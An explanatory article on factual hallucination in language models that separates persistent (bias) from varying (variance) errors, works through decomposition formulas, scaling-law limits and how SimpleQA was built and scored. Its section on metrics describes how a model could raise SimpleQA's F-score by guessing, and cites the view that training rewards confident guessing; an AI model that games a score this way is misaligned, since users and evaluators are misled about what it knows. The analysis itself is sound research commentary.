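# Hallucination in language models: persistent bias or variance?

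## Two kinds of error in a language model's factual answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions by predicting text one piece at a time. Much of what they write about the world is right, but their errors are usually written as fluently and confidently as the rest. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, though they use the word loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. That narrower sense is the useful one for factual questions, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model makes without signalling doubt. A model that answers "I don't know" has abstained rather than hallucinated.

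Hallucinations differ in whether the model repeats the same wrong answer when asked again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

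Other errors stay the same when the question is asked again. There is no seahorse emoji, but GPT-5, Claude and other models tend to say there is, as do many people. Theia Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, suggests that the models may have picked up the belief from human writing. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) changed the form of the prompts for TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and found that the models mostly kept to the same false answers.

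In statistical terms, the birthday answers show variance and the emoji answers show bias. The difference is usually illustrated with shots at a target. Shots scattered all around the bullseye have high variance, though their average may be close to the centre. If the shots instead cluster tightly up and to the left, they are biased, and firing more of them won't bring the average closer to the centre. Most models show some of both errors. "Bias" here means systematic error rather than prejudice, so a model can be biased about the height of a mountain.

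Three wrong birthdays can't be averaged into the right one. The closest equivalent for facts is to take the most frequent answer, which helps only if that answer is correct. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and at other times names G12D. If the correct answer is the more common of the two, the wrong answers are lapses. The birthday answers are scattered errors, in which the wrong answers differ from try to try and the right one hardly ever appears. In a fixed error, the same wrong answer returns regardless of the sampling or the wording. Scattered errors don't fit neatly under variance or bias, because the answers vary but repetition doesn't bring out the right one, so variation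 in a model's answers doesn't prove that the error will average out.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are adjustable numbers that start out random. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. This is repeated for trillions of tokens. The text isn't labelled "true" or "false", as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model learns what people write, and learns facts only to the extent that people write them. In the later stages, together called post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that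 human raters prefer. They also work to reduce hallucination, for instance by teaching the model to abstain.

The trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At zero, the software always picks the most probable candidate. This can make the two kinds of error hard to tell apart, because even a wild guess may come back identical every time and be mistaken for a settled belief.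 Rewording the question or sampling at a higher temperature may produce different answers and reveal that the original was a guess.

All this describes a model answering from its weights alone, or from its parametric knowledge. Many products now let the model search the web or a set of documents first. Search can correct an answer, but it doesn't change the weights, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes about hospital systems. The underlying error therefore returns when the search is switched off or finds nothing. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), grounding answers in documents has begun to improve accuracy, though not to 100%.

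A model can also misreport a document it has been given. Early research on text generation used "hallucination" mainly for this kind of error, and many papers still do. These errors are failures of faithfulness to a source, whereas the birthday answers are failures of factuality. A summary can repeat a falsehood because it is faithful to a mistaken article, or it can depart from the article and happen to be right. Error rates on summaries are therefore weak evidence of what a model can recall.

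### Why the difference matters

Taking a majority vote over several answers is a simple way to reduce errors caused by variance. If a model gets a question right on 80% of tries, and the tries are independent, at least two out of three answers will be right about 90% of the time, and voting over more answers does better still. Voting corrects occasional lapses, but it doesn't help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and it helps little when the wrong answers are scattered.

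Scattered errors can be detected because the model's answers to the same question disagree. Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford built a detector that samples about ten answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. The entropy is low when nearly all the answers fall into one group and high when they spread over many. Grouping by meaning is the important step, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the score ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over the exact wording and 50% for chance. The researchers took this as evidence that arbitrary errors made up a large share of all errors at the time.

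Those models are long out of date, but disagreement between a model's answers is still informative in newer ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a very simple way of using it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. On the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, all four models gave fewer wrong answers with this method. They also gave fewer right ones, as one would expect if some of the disagreement came from lapses.

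Such checks miss errors that a model makes consistently. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) when the detector came out. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from his group, OATML, lists wrong facts learned in training among the errors the method misses, along with failures to generalize from training to new settings. To address such errors, developers need better data, a check against an outside source, or a change in training.

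The two kinds of error also differ in the harm they can cause. Ganesh and colleagues gave two versions of the same small model, Llama3-8B, an exam question about which drug to give a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, one version changed its answer. The other always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, over the safer amoxicillin. A doctor who asked again with the options reordered would have noticed the first version's inconsistency, but would have been reassured by the second version because its answer stayed the same.

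An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish persistent errors from those that vary with the prompt. In the same study, models had between 25% and 30% accuracy on both TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, the medical test that supplied the Lyme question. Their mistakes on TruthfulQA were largely persistent, but on Med-HALT their answers to more than half of the questions changed with the prompt.

### The trouble with "confabulation"

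Some researchers prefer "confabulation" as a more exact word than hallucination. It is a clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. Two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, define it in conflicting ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, in that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the sampling. They explicitly exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because of its training data. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist however the question is reworded, the instructions are changed or the sampling settings are adjusted, with the model never expressing doubt. If even one of these variants produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion".

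The two definitions are not quite opposites, because Kim's group asks only whether the right answer ever appears, not whether the wrong answers agree. Three different wrong birthdays count as confabulation under either definition.

| Pattern over repeated tries | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error: the same wrong answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
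| Scattered error: varying wrong answers, the right one hardly ever | Confabulation | Confabulation, or semantic illusion if any try succeeds |
| Lapse: the right answer most often, with some misses | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

The middle row shows why "hardly ever" is a safer test than "never". A program that picked birthdays at random would have an even chance of hitting the right one within about 250 tries, and one lucky hit would turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion with no change in the model. Kim and colleagues accept that adding variants can move a question from confabulation to semantic illusion but never back. The models also got most semantic illusions wrong far too often for the errors to be lapses. The median rate of correct answers over 30 paraphrases was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model, so a majority vote would usually have failed. The split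 is still useful in practice. When Kim and colleagues tested 14 recent methods against hallucination, the ones meant to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

### Will the errors go away?

People who build, sell and criticise these systems have disagreed for years about whether hallucination can be fixed. In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast that a fix "may take a year or two" (*“We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem,” Says Sam Altman*, Analytics Vidhya, 2023). Within two months, O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech experts are starting to doubt...* that some specialists suspected the problem was permanent.

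One expectation is that scale, meaning more parameters, more training data, or both, will eliminate most hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* says that scaling up the kind of training used for that model "decreases hallucination rates", and the launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), expected the model to hallucinate less. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in an interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* that trustworthy answers were "several years away" and that computation had to keep growing in the meantime. By February 2026 Huang was describing AI as "no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* called that plainly false and noted that Nvidia profits when customers buy more computing power. OpenAI's own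 position had become more qualified by then. In September 2025 it wrote that spelling mistakes disappear with scale but errors about arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts do not, and that some questions will stay unanswerable for a model of any size. It still denied that hallucination is inevitable, since a model can abstain.

In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that hallucination is a chronic fault. His example is an AI-written biography that described the actor Harry Shearer, who comes from Los Angeles, as British. Marcus argues that words for entertainers often occur near the word "British", that a system that predicts words follows this association, and that nothing in the system checks the result against the world. He grants that the output is probabilistic and that not every model errs every time, but insists that "the problem is not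 going away", and cites OpenAI's o3, which hallucinated more than some of its predecessors.

Part of this case is weaker than it looks. The error rates of 15% to 60% that Marcus quotes come from questions about news articles the models had been given, so they measure faithfulness to a source. The complaint that models cannot check facts is also out of date, because models can now search. Kalai and colleagues count retrieval and tool use among the effective remedies, though they agree that hallucination persists in the best models. Finally, "chronic" does not mean "biased", because an error could persist through every new generation of models and still be a fresh guess each time.

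The blogger Scott Alexander attributes hallucinations to guessing. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares the model to a pupil in an exam that gives marks for right answers and takes none away for wrong ones. Such a pupil should write something in every blank, even "John Smith", and most pupils refrain only because they would be embarrassed. Alexander argues that training rewards correct guesses and does not punish wrong ones, so the model learns always to guess, and post-training then reduces the guessing to a level that companies find acceptable. Pretraining does adjust the weights after a poor prediction, but the model cannot decline to predict, because the text always has a next word. If Alexander is right, better incentives should help even where the model cannot gain more knowledge, and Kalai and colleagues reach much the same conclusion with a mathematical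 argument. Guessing explains the errors about birthdays well. It explains common myths less well, because the model may have learned the wrong answer from its training text.

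## How bias and variance are calculated, and what would tell them apart

Statisticians split error into bias and variance with a formula that is easiest to follow when the answer is a number. Suppose a mountain is 3,000 metres high, and on three tries a model answers 3,100, 3,200 and 3,300 metres. The average answer is 200 metres too high, so the squared bias is 200², or 40,000. The answers also lie 100, 0 and 100 metres from their own average, and the mean of those distances squared, about 6,667, is the variance. Together they come to 46,667, which is also the mean squared distance between the answers and the true height. The sum always works out this way:

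error = bias² + variance

Textbooks add a third term for noise in the true value, as when a patient's blood pressure differs from one reading to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI systems fail consistently or erratically, sets this term to zero. That is reasonable for a birthday, which has one right answer, as long as the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right date will look biased.

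### Answers that are not numbers

Dates and names have no useful average, but we can average how often each one comes up. To do this, we represent the model's answer as a list of every possible answer, with a 1 next to the one it gave and a 0 next to all the others. We represent the truth the same way. These lists are called "one-hot" because each contains a single 1. The Brier score, which is squared error for such lists, is the sum of the squared differences between the two. A right answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores 2 because the lists differ in two places, at the answer the model gave and at the correct one.

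Over many tries, the average of the model's lists is the frequency of each answer. Bias² is the Brier score of that average against the truth, and variance is the mean Brier score of the single answers against the average. In the notation of Hägele and colleagues,

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̂‖² + E‖f̂ − f‖²

where y is the truth, f is the answer on one try, f̂ is the average answer, and E means an average over tries. If the model names one answer each time, and the answers come up with frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on, the variance simplifies to

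variance = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

which is the chance that two independent tries disagree. Ganesh and colleagues measure consistency by the opposite chance, that two randomly chosen forms of the prompt produce the same answer, and they count a question as stable when this reaches 0.8.

Three imaginary models are each asked repeatedly for the birthday of someone born in autumn. The first has a fixed error and always answers 3 July. The second guesses blindly, picking each of 365 dates equally often. This fairly represents ignorance because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn. The third has a lapse, giving the right date on 60% of tries and the same wrong date on the other 40%. Its average differs from the truth by 0.4 on each of those two dates, so its bias² is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Its variance is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48.

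| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance as a share of error | Result of a long vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | The same wrong date |
| Uniform guess over 365 dates | 0.997 | 0.997 | 1.995 | 0.5 | Another guess |
| Lapse, right on 60% of tries | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.6 | The right date |

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They calculate it for a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, which gives a number from 0 to 1. At 0 every error is systematic, and at 1, according to their summary of the work, errors are random.

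That reading is safe near 0, but the blind guess has a share of only 0.5, and the lapse, where the model mostly gets the date right, has a higher one. When there is just one competing wrong answer, the share equals the rate of right answers. A model that is right on 51% of tries has a share of 0.51 and one that is right on 49% has a share of 0.49, yet a vote over many tries would settle on the right date for the first model and the wrong date for the second. If the right answer never comes up, the share can't exceed 0.5, however much the wrong answers vary. So if the share on a single question is above 0.75, the right answer must come up on more than half the tries. The share for a whole test doesn't support even that inference, because different mixtures of errors can produce the same figure. Two fixed errors and 25 lapses of the kind in the table have a combined share of exactly 0.5, the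 same as a test full of blind guesses.

Averaging the answers from several tries divides the variance by the number of tries and leaves the bias unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with OpenAI's o4-mini. For the blind guess, this eventually removes half of the error. The averaged answer gives every date a probability of 1/365, which reflects the model's ignorance and is better than a confident "3 July", but a single date picked from it still has only one chance in 365 of being right. For the lapse, the average puts 60% on the right date, so choosing the date with the higher probability removes the remaining error.

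### Two other scores

Some tests ask models for probabilities instead of a single answer. Hägele and colleagues asked commercial models to state how likely each option was, and they base their main results on a score suited to this, cross-entropy. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a model pays heavily for putting almost nothing on the truth. To split this error they use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

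KL(a‖b) = sum over all answers of a × log(a/b)

It is zero when the two sets are the same. The decomposition is then

E[−log f(right answer)] = KL(y‖f̄) + E[KL(f̄‖f)]

with bias as the first term on the right and variance as the second. The average f̄ is a geometric mean, which means averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, converting back, and rescaling so that they add up to one. Suppose that on a question with two options a model gives the right one 90% on one try and 10% on the next. The geometric mean is 50% for each. With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.69 and the variance 0.51, so the variance share is 0.42. The Brier version gives 0.39 for the same two answers. The resemblance is no accident, since Pfau's *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) derives a general decomposition of which both are special cases.

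The KL calculation can fail on one-hot answers because the logarithm of zero is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues add a tiny constant, 10⁻¹², to every probability. The size of this constant affects the variance share. For the blind guess over 365 dates, the share is 0.79 with their constant and 0.57 with a constant of 10⁻⁶, although the answers are identical. The team reports that the KL, Brier and right-or-wrong versions gave qualitatively similar results, which is some reassurance about the trends, but a KL share still isn't comparable with a Brier share.

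The right-or-wrong version, also called 0/1 loss, is closest to what a voter cares about. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, defines a model's "main prediction" as the answer that differs least, on average, from all its answers. This is the mean for squared error and the most frequent answer for 0/1 loss. Under 0/1 loss, bias is therefore 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and variance is how often the model gives a different answer. The lapse in the table has a bias of 0, a variance of 0.4 and an error rate of 0.4. Domingos shows that zero bias is equivalent to an older condition under which combining many predictions gives a nearly optimal result.

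If the two rates are swapped, so that the model is right on only 40% of tries, bias is 1 and variance is still 0.4, but the error rate is 0.6. The variance is subtracted from the bias here because, with two possible answers, every departure from the wrong favourite gives the right answer. With many possible answers, most departures give another wrong answer, so variance lowers the error rate very little. The blind guesser's variance of 0.997 lowers its error rate by 0.003, whichever wrong date is treated as its favourite. Hägele and colleagues give the multiplier on variance as plus or minus one, which is correct only for two options. They don't calculate error-incoherence for this version because variance adds to the error on some questions and subtracts from it on others.

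### Variance over what?

Domingos's predictions vary because the learner is trained again on different data. Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model and measure how its answers vary. For their multiple-choice tests, they put ten different sets of worked examples before each question and drew three answers for each set. Both call the result variance, but they measure different things. For a factual question, one could vary at least four things: the random sampling of the answer, the wording around the question, the training run, and the corpus (the text used for training).

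Averaging only reduces the variation that someone has actually introduced. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets this out for test scores, and the same arithmetic holds for a single question. In its simplest form, with V wordings and R samples of each,

variance of the average = (wording variance)/V + (sampling variance)/(V × R)

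Sampling one wording of a prompt a thousand times doesn't reduce the variance between wordings, so that variance is counted as bias. Setting the temperature to zero also hides the variance between samples, and in a model that reasons at length before answering, an early choice of token can then determine the result. Answers can still vary at temperature zero. Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone gave accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

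Using only a few tries distorts the split in the same direction. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays each have a frequency of one third, which gives a bias² of 1.33 and a variance of 0.67, as if two thirds of the error were systematic. This happens because an average of three answers still contains a third of the variance. The usual correction raises the variance estimate by half, to 1, and subtracts a third of that from the bias², which also becomes 1. Both are very close to 0.997, their value for a true blind guess.

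*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether a model's probability estimates are consistent with one another, and applies this correction to three wordings of each question. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency, 0.26 on a log-odds scale, and about the same amount of wording noise. After the correction, the inconsistency that persisted across wordings was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but only Gemini's was clearly above zero. These were judgments about evidence in the prompt, so they illustrate the method but reveal little about recall of facts.

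Varying the training run takes far more work. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared runs of small models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, that differed only in their random seed. By the end of training, the runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens they disagreed more than they had at the start, when every run gave all tokens nearly equal probability. Names and other content words were also less stable, and larger models returned to agreement faster. If the same holds for facts, a wrong answer that a small model consistently gives about an obscure person may depend on the random seed used to train it.

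*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies the KL split to groups of separately trained models. It calls the disagreement within a group "visible" and the avoidable error that all its members share "invisible", since comparing the members can't reveal it. Both shrink as models grow, and the shared error shrinks faster. In the Pythia family, a tenfold increase in parameters goes with about 37% less disagreement and 48% less shared error. These figures are for predicting the next token of ordinary text, most of which states no fact, and the estimate of shared error depends on an assumption about how predictable text can ever be. The paper also found that models which share most of their training before branching disagree much less. Several fine-tuned versions of one base model are therefore a poor substitute for separately trained models.

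*Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that retraining a large model many times to measure the variance from training would cost too much. A study of one finished commercial model can vary only the samples and the prompt wording, so it counts as bias any error that a new training run or a new corpus would have changed.

The split between bias and variance can depend heavily on whether the training corpus is held fixed. Suppose a web crawl has a 70% chance of picking up the only page that gives a certain birthday. Models trained on that page always answer correctly, and models trained without it always answer 3 July. For a finished model that missed the page, the error is all bias, with a bias² of 2 and a variance of 0. Across all the corpora that the crawl might have produced, 70% of models are right, so bias² is 0.18 and variance is 0.42. The error averaged over all these models is 0.6 under both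 calculations. Asking a model that missed the page again won't correct its answer, but training on another crawl probably would.

A claim that an error is bias is incomplete without a statement of what was held fixed, because the same error can be relabelled as variance under a different choice. Adlam and Pennington (2020) give an example in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They studied a simple mathematical model of a neural network, whose error rises sharply when the network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. One established convention counts this spike as bias. Two others count it as variance, one attributing it to the random starting weights and the other to the choice of training data. Adlam and Pennington's finer split attributes it to the interaction between the two, which is why averaging over either one removes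 it.

### Errors that survive scaling

Neither decomposition shows whether an error would disappear in a larger model. For that one needs a curve, and researchers usually write it as

error(N) = floor + c × N^(−a)

where N is the number of parameters or the amount of training data, c sets the height of the curve and a sets how fast it falls. With a = 0.3, each tenfold increase in N halves the part of the error above the floor. A persistent bias in the strong sense is one with a floor above zero, so that no increase in N would remove it.

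Bias at one model size does not always persist at larger sizes, and errors that persist are not always pure bias. A fixed error, which counts as bias, may vanish in the next larger model. A blind guess about a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text will stay a blind guess at every size, so its total error has a floor of 1.995, half of which is variance. It therefore makes sense to plot bias and variance separately against model size. Hägele and colleagues do this, but their scaling law has no floor, so their slopes can show which part falls faster but not whether either will stop falling.

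It also matters what N stands for. A common form of the scaling law, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use, has separate terms for parameters and data:

loss = floor + (term that shrinks with parameters) + (term that shrinks with data)

If a developer enlarges the model without changing the data, the curve levels off at the floor plus the data term. A fact missing from the corpus would produce this kind of plateau, and adding a document that states the fact might help where adding parameters wouldn't.

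The best-known floors are in next-token loss, and they are easily mistaken for floors under hallucination. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) attributes the loss floor to the unpredictability of text. For example, nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "For lunch I had" will continue. A model that reached this floor would predict as well as possible, and its loss would still be above zero even if it made no false statements. Finding a floor under factual error therefore requires plotting factual error directly.

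Even with the right quantity on the graph, a few sizes are rarely enough. Take two invented laws for the error rate of a model with N billion parameters:

- with a floor: 20% + 20% × N^(−0.3)
- without a floor: 40% × N^(−0.125)

At 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters, the law with a floor gives error rates of 40.0%, 34.4% and 30.0%, and the law without one gives 40.0%, 34.9% and 30.0%. A test of 1,000 questions couldn't reliably distinguish them, because its standard error at these rates is about 1.5 percentage points, three times the largest gap between the two sets of figures. At 1,000 billion parameters, the laws predict 22.5% and 16.9%. Beyond that, the first levels off just above 20% while the second keeps falling towards zero.

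Real fits have the same weakness. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted next-token loss for six Pythia models with and without a floor, and the choice changed the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two. The version with a floor fitted much better there, so a floor can be worth including, but its fitted height can be unreliable. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) fitted the usual formula to curves whose true floor was exactly zero and got floor shares from 0.01 to 0.98, depending on the shape of the curve. Small models' results also depend heavily on training settings. Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law after trying 4 settings per size and needed 256 for an accurate one, and they warn that extrapolation compounds small errors. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that an exponent describes one family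 of models over the measured range, and that a new training method can change both the slope and the floor. Convincing evidence of a floor would be a curve that has visibly flattened over a wide range of model sizes, for questions whose answers were in the training text.

### Tests that separate the errors

The easiest test is to ask the question again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, take a model's wrong answer at temperature zero and draw 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 mean the same thing, they call the error self-consistent, and otherwise inconsistent. This works as a test for a fixed error, but the result depends on the temperature. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time at a temperature of 1. Fifteen samples at that setting would all agree about 21% of the time. At 0.5 the same answer has a probability of nearly 99%, and all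 fifteen would agree about 83% of the time. The test therefore counts some strong leanings as fixed errors, which is a reason to reword the question as well. The "inconsistent" group also mixes scattered errors with lapses, and separating them requires checking which answer came up most often.

Comparing models helps to locate the cause of a fixed error. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The remaining errors can't all come from falsehoods that any model would pick up. But the two models differ in size, corpus and training method, and the comparison doesn't show which of these was responsible.

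The effect of enlarging the model is harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues found that the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level as models grew, while the number of inconsistent ones declined. The self-consistent errors may not be the same ones at each size, because a larger model may correct some of them and consistently give wrong answers to other questions on which a smaller model's answers varied. Checking this requires tracking individual questions across model sizes. The table lists the results expected from each kind of error, with the model's size and data held constant except where the test changes them.

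| Test | Fixed error | Scattered error | Lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample, at a temperature above zero | The same wrong answer | Varying wrong answers, so a vote doesn't help | The right answer wins the vote |
| Reword the question | The same wrong answer | The wrong answers change again | The right answer usually stays in the lead |
| Compare separately trained models | The same wrong answer if both learned it from common text; otherwise they differ | Unrelated wrong answers | Usually the same right answer |
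| Enlarge the model | Remains if the training text is wrong; may go if the smaller model had mixed up two facts | Declines if the fact is in the training text; remains if it is missing | Becomes rarer |
| Add data | Goes if the new text outweighs the falsehood; remains if it repeats it | Declines if the new text contains the fact | Becomes rarer if the new text repeats the fact |

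## What SimpleQA and later benchmarks measure

Most published figures on hallucination come from asking a model each question once, because repeating questions, rewording them and comparing several models takes many runs. The tester uses a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and counts the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The best-known benchmark for short factual questions is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024. The way OpenAI chose the questions, wrote the key and graded the answers affects what the scores can show about persistent and varying errors.

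### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

Long answers are hard to grade because they can contain dozens of separate claims. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking only for single facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) or whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira).

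Human annotators wrote the questions. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time and was findable by the end of 2023. For example, an annotator could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The annotator supplied a web page that supported the answer, and a second annotator answered the question independently. OpenAI kept the question only if the two annotators agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites.

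The questions also had to be hard. Annotators saw answers from four OpenAI models while writing, and they could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let in some easier questions and make the test of some use for small models.

SimpleQA contains 4,326 questions. About a third ask for a date and a quarter for a person's name. Wikipedia was among the sources for roughly 3,500 of the questions, so most of the answers probably appear in the training text of any model trained on Wikipedia. Wrong answers are therefore likely to come more often from a failure to store or recall a fact than from its absence in the training text.

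To estimate how many items were faulty, OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 randomly chosen ones. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The team checked them by hand and found that 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the annotator's, such as giving only the year when the question also asked for the month. The other 28 revealed problems with the items themselves, which gives the estimate of about 3%. In one case, reputable websites disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. In another, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. The estimate assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong answer. It would also miss a wrong reference answer if all three annotators had copied it from the same mistaken source.

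A language model compares each answer with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two. Suppose the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is marked incorrect, even if it expresses uncertainty. SimpleQA's error figures therefore include some answers that express doubt, which are not hallucinations in the narrower sense.

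Of the eight models in the first SimpleQA results, from 2024, o1-preview did best, with 42.7% right. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right, 28.9%, but also far fewer wrong, 36.1%. The questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4, but Claude also did poorly on them, so they were probably hard for models in general.

### One set of answers, several rankings

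Kalai and colleagues show the problem with accuracy as a metric by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. Their figures come from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of that model. The first three rows of the table are the published results, and the others are calculated from them.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
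| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right as a share of attempts | 46% | 24% |
| F-score | 30% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong as a share of all not right | 33% | 99% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy but does worse on every other measure that combines the counts. Its F-score is slightly lower, and its hallucination rate is far higher.

The F-score is SimpleQA's own summary figure. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are right, which works out as

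F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. For gpt-5-thinking-mini this is 44/148, or 29.7%, and for o4-mini it is 48/199, or 24.1%. Adam Kalai pointed out a loophole to the SimpleQA team: a model can always raise its F-score by guessing when it is more than 50% sure. The algebra allows even worse guesses. Turning one abstention into an attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice the chance of success to the numerator, so a guess pays whenever that chance exceeds half the current F-score. For gpt-5-thinking-mini the threshold is about 15%.

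Wei and colleagues suggest a score without the loophole. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses p points, where the user chooses p. With p set to 9, a model's total is positive only if more than 90% of its attempts are right, and no model in their paper managed that. The choice of p hardly affects how the two OpenAI models rank. They tie when p is 0.04, so o4-mini scores higher only if the user thinks a wrong answer does less than 1/25 as much harm as a right answer does good.

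The two-point lead in accuracy also doesn't show that o4-mini knows more. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed on the 52% of questions where it abstained and got one in 26 of them right, it would have matched o4-mini's accuracy. A low hallucination rate doesn't show knowledge either. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would beat both models on hallucination rate and right-minus-wrong score, with 0% and 0. None of these measures separates the kinds of error, so o4-mini's wrong answers on 75% of the questions could be fixed errors, scattered errors or lapses.

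### What the successors repaired

SimpleQA quickly became a standard test, but researchers at Google then found many problems with it. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, eight about regional vehicle-registration codes in India and seven about episodes of *South Park*. Such clusters probably came from single annotators who had found an easy way to produce hard questions. A model that is weak on Colombian local history loses up to 2.7 points for a single gap in its knowledge.

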